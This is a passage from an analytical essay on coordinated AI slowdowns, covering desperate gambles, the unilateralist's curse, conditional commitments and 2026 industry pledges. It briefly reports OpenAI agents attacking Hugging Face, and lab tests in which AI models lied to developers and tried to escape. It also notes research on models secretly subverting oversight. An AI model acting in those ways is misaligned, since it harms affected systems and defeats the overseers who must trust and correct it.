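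Their main case is Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. Germany's leaders expected to lose a long war and feared that poor peace terms would bring revolution at home. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were mistaken, the Admiralty asked where he expected it to stand by autumn if it didn't use the submarines. He had asked about *q* and *r*₂, but the Admiralty responded about *r*₀. The generals privately expected the plan to bring the United States into the war, and in April it did.

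Goemans and Fey chose this case because it fits their argument, and they acknowledge that it cannot replace a systematic test. Chiozza and Goemans come closer to one in *Leaders and International Conflict*, which draws on more than 80 years of conflicts. They argue that leaders who expect to be removed by a coup or revolution have little to lose from conflict and much to gain, while the reverse is true of leaders who expect to leave through elections. Prorok (2013) similarly argues that leaders who are blamed for a civil war have a reason to prolong a losing fight.

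The closest counterpart in AI is a company or state that is losing the race. Campaigners may have a milder version of the same problem if their reputations depend on a dramatic success. A person who simply fears extinction has no private reason to prefer the gamble, because they would die along with everyone else. That removes the conflict of interest but doesn't improve their estimate of *q*, and they may find the Admiralty's reply just as tempting.

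British leaders knew about the submarine threat and still offered terms they knew Germany would reject. Anyone drafting a halt faces a similar risk, because a developer or state that expects the agreement to ruin it may prefer a desperate gamble to signing.

### Yudkowsky's warning and a reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that catastrophe is very likely, yet he has argued at length against desperate gambles. His essay "Death with Dignity", published on 1 April 2022, had a partly joking title but a mostly serious argument. He suggested that people who see almost no hope should aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, so moving from a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.2% is worth about as much as moving from 33% to 50%.

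The scale gives people something to work for when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival near zero. It does not change which attempts pass the test, because the log odds rise whenever the probability of survival rises. The 0.4 points in the example equal about 0.02 bits.

The essay considers someone with a clever scheme who reasons that, if the scheme cannot work, everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well act as if it will. Yudkowsky has several objections, and most of them concern a term in the test:

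- Plans in an untested field work much less often than they seem likely to, so the real *p* is lower than the estimate.
- People who wave away objections with "otherwise we're doomed" tend to produce schemes that do active harm, so *q* is higher.
- Such schemes draw money and people away from realistic work, which raises *f*.

He adds that people rarely make just one convenient assumption. Someone who relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%.

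Yudkowsky even says that a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working in such a field really has no chance. Taken literally, this would rule out every long shot, including the international ban he now campaigns for. It is more plausible as a warning to lower one's estimates, particularly for complicated plans that nobody else has checked.

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts most of this but objects to the slogan, which sounds like resignation. Its alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game, known as "outs", and plays as if one of them will come, because cautious play that only limits the damage would lose anyway. With two outs in a deck of forty, the next draw has a 5% chance of being one.

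The post distinguishes an unlikely assumption that is comfortable to make from something that has to go right in any future where people survive. It does not recommend betting everything on one unlikely scheme. If every good outcome requires several unlikely things, it is reasonable to work on one of them while doubting that the others will happen. A joint halt might be one of these requirements, but only for somebody who thinks safety research cannot succeed in time without it.

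Readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replied that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A plan that looks like the only way to survive may close off others that its author never noticed. In the example above, humanity survives 55 times out of 100 without the attempt, so most of the good outcomes don't require a gamble, whereas a losing card player has nothing comparable to protect. The advice to plan for the winnable worlds therefore works best when *r*₀ is very high, and even then only if the plan does little harm in worlds where people would have survived without it.

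One reader also imagined a hundred people following this advice separately, and expected them to work at cross-purposes.

### The unilateralist's curse

If many people can each take a drastic step on their own, the person who takes it is likely to be the one who has most overestimated its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less. In the model of the curse, all the agents want the best for everyone, and each makes an honest, unbiased estimate with some random error.

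Suppose that the attempt in the example really has a 20% chance of backfiring. It then adds 1.1 points of risk on balance, and nobody should make it. Suppose also that several groups could each launch it, and that their estimates of its value scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Each group then has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the attempt is worthwhile. If *N* groups judge independently and any one of them can go ahead, the chance that somebody does is

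1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ,

which is 16% for one group, about 50% for four and about 82% for ten. The attempt becomes more likely as the number of groups grows, although its merits have not changed.

Now suppose the attempt goes ahead only if at least three of five groups agree. The chance of making the same mistake falls to about 3%, compared with 58% if any one group could act alone. The curse is therefore much less of a worry for proposals that others can refuse. An overly optimistic group can sabotage a data centre on its own, but if it proposes a treaty, it has to convince people who do not share its error.

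The curse is worse for irreversible acts because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting and as a reminder of home. Many others could have done the same, and it took only one person who saw no harm in it. The curse is milder if people can undo an act, though they may still waste effort undoing it, perhaps repeatedly if someone keeps doing it again. A public call for a halt is in between. Others are free to ignore it, but the people who raised a false alarm would still lose some credibility.

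The curse can also work against a halt, because any one party can block an agreement that every party has to sign. With five parties, a treaty worth 1.1 points and the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one party wrongly refuses. Requiring everyone's consent protects against bad agreements but also blocks many good ones.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action against the view that the curse is a reason for restraint, and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. When an act is beneficial, it helps to have many people who could do it, as when a cover-up at an AI company deserves exposure and there are a dozen potential whistleblowers instead of one.

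*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that agents can largely escape the curse by taking their own fallibility into account. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be when the true values of possible acts vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four the threshold is a full standard deviation. If errors are around 1.1 points, an apparent gain of 0.4 points is below the threshold even for two groups. But these thresholds apply only to attempts that one group could make without the others' agreement.

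Building superintelligence is also a unilateral act, and the developer most likely to do it first is the one that most underestimates the danger. Anyone who uses the unilateralist's curse to argue against a unilateral attempt at a halt should accept the same argument against a unilateral launch of superintelligence.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

People often object that this kind of reasoning could justify anything. Suppose a plan has a one in a million chance of reducing the risk from 45% to 7% and no chance of backfiring. On average, it would save about 3,000 people now alive, and vastly more if future generations count. That seems to justify almost any ordinary sacrifice, including other people's lives, and any crank with a scheme for saving the world could make the same argument.

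One reply is that huge stakes raise the gain from success and the loss from backfire equally. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than people assume, both grow a thousandfold and the result of the test stays the same. For the plan just described, a one in 390,000 chance of raising the risk to 60% would cancel the benefit. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, or even tell whether such a plan does more good than harm.

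This answers the objection when the worry is backfire, but it is less convincing when the plan does harm in other ways. If the plan requires ruining a few thousand people, and the risk of backfire really is negligible, its expected benefit still exceeds its expected harm. Ignoring probabilities below some level, as some people conclude we should, requires an arbitrary cutoff and would permit many acts that are each almost harmless but together very dangerous. A better rule is to demand evidence for a probability estimate before using it to justify serious harm, and such evidence hardly ever exists for an estimate of one in a million.

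The objection is a good reason to distrust schemes with minute chances of success, but it does not count against every attempt that will probably fail. A 5% chance, for example, is large enough that people have surgery or buy insurance because of it, and they can sometimes look at how similar efforts have turned out.

### How despair distorts the estimate

The result in the example depends on the 45% estimate for *r*₀, the risk without the attempt. If the true figure is below about 42% and *r*₁ and *r*₂ stay the same, the attempt fails the test. It would look clearly worthwhile using Irving's estimate of 50%, but clearly harmful using Scott Alexander's upper figure of one in three. Overestimating *r*₀ makes success look more beneficial, and a backfire less damaging, than they would be.

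People who despair are likely to overestimate it. They are also most inclined to act, so this error and the unilateralist's curse reinforce each other.

In a discussion under *Given we're not on track to control fully autonomous systems to stay safe*, one commenter considered the situation so dire that they tentatively favoured running a computer program sent by an alien civilisation, if a message containing one ever arrived. They also saw some hope in a small group taking over the world with technology that scans brains for loyalty. Another reader asked whether the advice was to pray for a revolution or an alien invasion and not bother talking to one's representative. The first commenter replied that they also supported ordinary political efforts, and admitted to a largely unconscious wish to draw attention to the harsher side of life.

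Despair can distort serious judgements too. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction might produce a bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on one and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues report that he later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat (*r*₀ in the test) and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively (the danger of backfire). They leave open whether he was wrong to speak, given what he knew.

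*What would we do if alignment were futile?* was written before ChatGPT, and its author no longer endorses it, but it is a useful exercise. It supposes that research into making AI pursue the aims people intend is on course to fail. Most of its proposed responses are fairly conventional, such as persuading leading researchers, tightening export controls and spending twenty times as much on safety. On the author's rough guess that progress grows with the square root of spending, the extra money would fit 22 years of research into five. The figures are guesses, but they show that a grim view of the future does not reduce *f* to zero. In the discussion below the essay, the author warns that a false belief in impending doom leads to bad decisions, such as wasting resources and making life worse for innocent researchers.

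None of this shows that *r*₀ is low. People who build AI or have invested in it have their own reasons to underestimate the danger, and people who are frightened may still be right about it. The sensible precaution is to have people who aren't proposing the gamble estimate *r*₀, and to settle on that estimate before anyone describes the plan.

### Moral limits

An attempt might pass the test and still require fraud, sabotage or killing. People who would still reject it do so for two different reasons.

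The practical reason to avoid lying and violence is that they don't work. Yudkowsky argues that if decent people lie whenever it seems useful, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. He also sees no point in giving up one's ethics for a plan that won't save the world anyway. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* agrees that most violent plans would fail, and says that its advice doesn't give anyone permission to carry them out. Honesty is especially important in a final coordination attempt, because rivals have to believe each other's promises. A developer that exaggerates the evidence of danger to win support for a halt might get a quick agreement, but lose it as soon as somebody checks the evidence.

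But the practical reason against harmful plans no longer applies if somebody finds one that would work. The moral reason still applies, because people have a claim not to be killed or defrauded, and a net gain of 0.4 points doesn't remove that claim. Many philosophers who accept such claims still think they are overridden when enough lives are at stake, and nothing could put more lives at stake than human extinction.

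Even so, this exception covers acts that would prevent the disaster, or very probably would. If people made twenty attempts with the odds in the example, on average one would succeed, two would increase the danger and seventeen would achieve nothing. The nineteen failures would harm their victims without averting anything. It is hard to see how the exception could cover such attempts, even if their expected value is positive.

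If a last-ditch attempt backfired, everyone alive would suffer the consequences, and hardly any of them would have agreed to take the risk. AI developers are in a weak position to make this objection, since they didn't ask the public either, but that doesn't give anyone else permission to risk other people's lives.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper that preceded the journal article, suggest that people in this position should "comply in action, defy in thought". They can go on believing that the majority is wrong, but should follow existing laws and customs if everyone doing so would remove the curse. The difficulty is that existing institutions may be allowing the catastrophe. But Bostrom and colleagues require deference only where it would remove the curse, and deferring to laws that let each developer decide for itself whether to launch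 superintelligence would not.

People can also do a lot within the law. Researchers can resign, refuse certain work, or campaign for new laws. A company can stop its project, or openly offer to stop if its rivals do. Such an offer wrongs nobody, because the rivals are free to decline it.

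## Commitments to stop if others stop

A conditional commitment is a promise to stop or slow that takes effect only if named others do the same. A simple example is an open offer to stop if rivals do. If the others refuse, the party that made the offer has no obligation to stop or slow and keeps its competitive position.

An unconditional pledge applies whatever anyone else does. Anthropic's original pause pledge was nearly unconditional, with exceptions for reckless competitors. A treaty binds states to a text they negotiated together, whereas a single company can make a conditional commitment quickly and on its own. An expression of sympathy, such as "a slower pace would be better", obliges nobody to act.

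Sympathy is the easiest of these to mistake for a conditional commitment, because both can be expressed as "we would stop if the others did". One way to tell them apart is to ask whether any specific action by the others would oblige the speaker to stop.

### The 52% threshold

In the two-player game where the chance of catastrophe is 0.6 if one player races and 0.7 if both do, a player whose rival stops gets 5 by stopping and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the player gets 0.4 by stopping and 1.5 by racing. Stopping is therefore better by 1 if the rival stops and worse by 1.1 if the rival races, so a player should stop only if it is more than about 52% confident that the rival will stop.

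Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will stop, so it races. The rival then promises to stop if the developer does. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that this promise is binding, and if it isn't, the 40% estimate still applies. Its estimate of the chance that the rival will stop rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%, and it now does better by stopping. Even a 21% chance that the promise is binding would have been enough. If the developer's initial estimate had been 10%, the chance that the promise is binding would have needed to be about 47%.

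The promise also removes the temptation to race in the hope of getting 4, which a player might otherwise get if its rival has stopped. If the rival stops only when it sees the player stop, racing always leads to a race, and the player gets 1.5. If *c* is the chance that the rival responds as promised, stopping is better when 0.4 + 4.6*c* is more than 1.5, so *c* needs to be only above about 24%. This assumes that the rival can see what the player has done and respond before the race is decided.

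A promise alone achieves nothing in the version of the game with chances of 0.3 and 0.4, where racing is always the better choice. A player that breaks its promise while the other stops gets 7 instead of 5. Both players know this, so neither believes the other. Even a player that was certain its rival would stop would still race.

A penalty of more than 2 for breaking the promise changes this, because the player that breaks it then ends up with less than 5. The game becomes an assurance game. With a penalty of 3, each player should stop if it is at least 70% confident that the other will stop. So parties that think racing is very dangerous mainly need to know each other's intentions, while parties that think it is only moderately dangerous also need enforcement.

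### Assurance contracts

Conditional promises can deadlock. If two developers each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can race forever without breaking their word.

An assurance contract avoids this because it binds nobody until enough parties have signed, and then binds all the signatories at once. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, charging backers only if total pledges reach a target.

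In the two-player game, a contract that needs both signatures is safe to sign at any level of confidence in the other player. If the other player doesn't sign, both race and get 1.5 each, as they would have without the contract. If it does sign, both stop and get 5 each. The 52% threshold no longer applies, as long as both players keep the contract. If one of them might cheat, the other again has to consider how far it trusts its rival.

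With more parties, the contract must specify how many signatures it needs to take effect. Suppose five developers decide independently and each has a 90% chance of signing. A contract that needs all five has a 59% chance of taking effect, and one that needs only four has a 92% chance. But the four-signature contract could leave one developer racing, and the one that refuses to sign may well be the most reckless.

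A contract can be written to take effect only once particular parties, or parties responsible for a minimum share of the activity, have signed. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect only after at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55% of emissions, had joined. Strict requirements can keep an agreement from taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not come into force.

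### What makes such a promise bind

A conditional promise needs five things if others are to rely on it:

- It has to name the parties whose restraint it depends on. If the condition is "everyone else", the promiser can always point to somebody who hasn't stopped.
- It needs a trigger that outsiders can observe, so that everyone knows when the obligation begins.
- Somebody other than the promiser has to check whether the parties are keeping their word.
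- Breaking the promise has to cost something, and in a game where racing always pays, the cost has to exceed the gain from cheating.
- The arrangement has to be legal, because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to.

Several companies and governments made statements in 2026 that resemble conditional commitments, and most of them lack at least three of the five.

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

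Anthropic's policy contains the most detailed examples. In Appendix A of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic describes three scenarios in which its actions depend on its competitors.

Two of the scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic also treats the threshold as passed if AI capabilities are advancing at least twice the fastest pace ever sustained without much help from AI, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration looks likely.

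In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This commits the company to use its lead to work on safety, but it only requires rivals to be behind and doesn't depend on whether they have stopped.

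The second scenario is closer to a real conditional commitment. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In the third, a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

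None of the scenarios covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic feared such a race when it dropped its pause pledge, and it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. The second promise could also lead to deadlock if every developer made it and did nothing more, because each could wait for the others to become safe first.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell when these promises apply. Anthropic acknowledges that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it clarified that a model would not meet the threshold if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company decides for itself which scenario it is in, and expects to often lack the information to be sure. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether the company has followed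 its procedures, but doesn't focus on whether its judgements were right. The board can also change the policy, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic has revised it four times since February, though many of the changes were minor.

### Other statements in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, someone asked Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He replied "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. That condition is very demanding, and even if it were met, he had agreed only to advocate a pause. Amodei also said at Davos that a slower pace would be better, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

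Transformer describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would keep going even if its rivals stopped. That may be right, but wanting everyone to slow down is equally consistent with an assurance game, in which each company would hold back if its rivals did. Hassabis's answer suggests that he would want to hold back, though it was a single remark on a panel.

The employees who signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They signed as individuals and made no promises for their companies, although some of them run those companies. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

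The signatories also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Even so, the statement probably raised confidence a little, because it showed each company that senior people at its rivals wanted the option of slowing down.

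On 12 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever others did.

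The second step depends on China, which would not be part of it. Amodei wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. If a Chinese developer narrowed that lead, these companies would therefore have less room to slow down.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Only Altman added a promise, which concerned oversight. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he called the commitment to independent evaluators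 a great idea and wrote "we will do the same". None of the three replies gave a speed, a date or a condition for slowing down.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page text calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Amodei described it as only "a start". The companies pledged to accept oversight while pressing ahead, and did not make the pledge conditional on anyone slowing down.

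A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats beforehand. Such a channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either side to slow down.

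The table scores each case on the five requirements. The legal column is a rough judgement, since no court has ruled on any of them.

| Case | Named parties | Observable trigger | Outside checker | Cost of breaking it | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix A, Anthropic in the lead | Partly | Partly | Procedure only | Reputation | Probably |
| Appendix A, rivals have strong safety | Partly | Partly | Procedure only | Reputation | Probably |
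| Appendix A, a rival has a better safeguard | No | Partly | Procedure only | Slight | Probably |
| Hassabis at Davos | Everyone | No | No | Slight | Nothing agreed |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No | No | No | None | Probably |
| Amodei's first step, with Altman's reply | Two companies | No condition | Yes | Reputation | Probably |
| Amodei's second step | Partly | Not yet | First step would supply one | Not yet | Doubtful |
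| Amodei's third step | Partly | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Yes, between states |
| White House Accord | Yes | No condition | Yes | Reputation | Probably |
| US–China channel | Yes | Any AI incident | No | None | Yes |

Only two rows have both definite parties and an outside checker, and neither includes a promise to slow down. The promises that involve delay are in Appendix A, and Anthropic itself judges whether their conditions hold.

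### What the companies have done since

Most of the progress has been on the outside checker. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

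OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should make it easier to judge the assessment's value.

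In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to the full version. If it doesn't, Altman's reply will be an early example of a leader promising to match a rival and then doing less.

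These evaluators would also need a wider task to check a slowdown. Apollo's team will look for signs that models are subverting their training or oversight, but checking a slowdown would require knowing how much computing power the company was using and how quickly its unreleased models were improving. Amodei did intend embedded evaluators to verify promises about pace, and people already inside a company could take this on faster than a new inspectorate. But Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

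### Competition law

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced what customers get for their money. As evidence they cite the public posts of 12 September and the employees' statement from July, though these were too vague to commit anyone to a slowdown.

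The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, which developers call futile. But they read the law as forbidding companies from coordinating a slowdown, even though that might work.

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by their effects on competition, but they condemn "naked" restraints, which serve only to limit competition. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about a joint slowdown. Almost none wanted Congress to pass an exemption, and most thought existing law was adequate, ideally with guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department, for example, can issue a business review letter telling companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan.

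One of the experts was less sure that safety could justify a slowdown at all, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in the *National Society of Professional Engineers* case. The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this defence. A joint slowdown might fail in the same way if its only justification is its supporters' belief that competition makes AI unsafe.

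The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration has dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. For now, an assurance contract is the most promising design but also carries the most legal risk, because it is an explicit agreement between competitors to restrict what they develop. A policy like Appendix A is safer because one company adopts it alone, but it is much less binding. Agreements between governments don't carry this legal risk.

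### Are conditional promises too cheap?

A promise to pause if others do commits a company to little if nobody expects the others to pause. If a company thinks a worldwide pause has a 1% chance of happening, its expected loss from promising to join is a hundredth of what it would lose by pausing for certain. It still gets credit for being responsible, and it can blame the others when no pause happens. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar criticism on the day Amodei's essay came out. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

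The criticism is fair to Hassabis's answer at Davos, because no set of companies could have met a condition that included every country. It is weaker against conditional promises in general, because they require little at first, which lets a company make one without falling behind. Sacks's dare was to hold back unilaterally, and a company that would stop only if others did can sincerely refuse it. The condition also becomes more likely to be met as companies sign. If a promise names four companies and three have signed, the fourth can bring it into force by signing, and all four would then have to stop.

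Companies can make their promises more believable by first taking a step that insincere companies would be less willing to take. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or break a promise to stop. If both kinds of rival would make the promise, the developer's confidence stays at 50% after hearing it, just below the level it needs to stop too. Now suppose the rival also gives access to outside evaluators, which every sincere company would do but only 60% of insincere ones would. The developer's confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 63%, which is enough for it to stop. By this reasoning, the access that Anthropic has given METR is better evidence of its intentions than anything its leaders have said about pace. The access would be even better evidence if granting it were riskier for a company that planned to cheat.

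### Should companies set the pace?

Some critics object to companies making these agreements at all. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The subscribers' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between the most powerful companies govern its safety. One of the Chamber's experts thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not favour safety, and wanted regulation before models are released.

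Part of this objection is that companies might use an agreement to slow down for competitive advantage. They might keep the money they save on research, and they could protect their position if they also help write the rules for smaller rivals. But a slowdown that binds only the leaders is a poor way to protect their position, because it gives everyone else time to catch up. The suspicion is more justified when the leaders ask for legal protection from competitors as well as permission to slow down.

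The other part of the objection is about legitimacy. A few executives would be deciding how fast a technology that affects everyone should advance, and they could relax the limits as privately as they set them. Without an agreement, though, the same executives decide the pace separately and under pressure to hurry. The objection therefore supports public oversight of a joint slowdown more than it supports preventing one. Oversight could include publishing the agreement, letting outsiders check it, and giving governments the right to demand more.

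### What is known of China's position

China's leaders have said little in public to show whether they would slow down if the United States did. At the September summit, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). That is compatible with both slowing down and racing under firm state supervision.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments describing their agreement in almost the same words. Both would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for incidents, with the next exchange due in or by November. Neither statement mentions limits on development. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page account was light on detail. During the September calls for a slowdown, Berkowitz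 wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment".

If Chinese leaders think racing is as dangerous as in the 0.6 and 0.7 game, a credible American promise alone could change their choice. If their view is closer to the 0.3 and 0.4 game, they would race even if they believed the promise, and only penalties would change that. General statements about human control are consistent with both views. An American offer to slow down by a stated amount if China did the same, with a proposed method of checking, would reveal more, because Chinese leaders would have to accept it, refuse it or ask for different terms.

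## When to make the attempt: warning incidents and past cases

Anyone planning such an offer also has to decide when to make it. While AI systems are fairly weak, the evidence of danger is thin and persuades few people. By the time it persuades most people, a developer may already have built the system that a halt would have prevented. *The AI Safety community*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this problem for campaigners as a choice between "crying wolf" over minor incidents and waiting too long for a major one.

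### Now or next year

Suppose that there can be only one attempt. If people make it now, it has a 5% chance of success. If they wait a year, more people will take the danger seriously and the chance will be 12%. But the opportunity may vanish in the meantime, because somebody builds the dangerous system first or because the main governments stop talking to each other. If *h* is the probability of this, waiting is better when

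0.12(1 − *h*) > 0.05,

which means when *h* is below about 58%.

This limit amounts to a 7% chance of losing the opportunity each month, so someone could think the opportunity will probably be gone within a year and still do better by waiting.

Two complications lower the limit. The first is that a halt next year may achieve less than a halt now, because developers will have more capable systems by then and safety researchers will have less time. In the earlier long-shot example, success removed 38 points of risk. If a year's delay cuts that to 30, waiting is better only when *h* is below about 47%.

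The other complication is that people may get a second attempt after all. Someone who tries now and fails can try again next year if the opportunity is still there, though the failure will probably have made success less likely. If *h* is 30%, waiting gives an 8.4% chance of success, and trying now is the better plan as long as the second attempt would have more than about a 5% chance.

The calculation depends heavily on the 12%, and someone who expects the odds to more than double in a year should be able to say why. One possible reason is an alarming incident. Suppose there is a one in five chance of an incident that would raise the odds of agreement to 40%, and that without one they stay at 5%. The average is then 12%. If the incident would raise the odds only to 15%, the average is 7%, and waiting is better only when *h* is below about 29%. So the case for waiting depends largely on how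 much such an incident would raise the odds.

### The hope for a warning incident

A warning incident is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that changes what people will support. Most writers call it a "warning shot". Because the definition depends on people's reactions, nobody can be sure an event was a warning incident until some time afterwards. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term as a public display of misalignment that doesn't threaten humanity's existence. This narrower definition would exclude a terrorist attack planned with AI's help.

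*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues in detail that a crisis could open the way to agreement. In normal times, it argues, binding agreement is close to impossible. The United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate the industry at home, and China cannot accept outsiders examining its companies' models and training methods. A crisis makes inaction politically damaging for leaders, leaves less time to decide, and weakens the people who would normally block a decision.

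The usual example is the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when a reactor exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, governments had agreed on two conventions, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other respond. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did no harm outside the United States and led to no treaty.

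Wilkinson and colleagues identify four things that decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules: how people interpret the event, whether someone has accepted authority to act, whether channels for making decisions already exist, and whether the main parties' interests are close enough. They add that the opportunity is usually brief. The two Chernobyl conventions, however, only obliged governments to report accidents and help each other. They did not require anyone to close a reactor, and a joint halt to AI development would be much more demanding.

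### Why an incident might not help

People may explain the incident away. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that AI models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the world had responded with "a collective shrug". The tests were artificial and the models misbehaved only occasionally, so each result was easy to dismiss. The page predicted that slightly more determined attempts would not make the news either. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that some earlier warnings failed because even the experts disagreed about what was happening.

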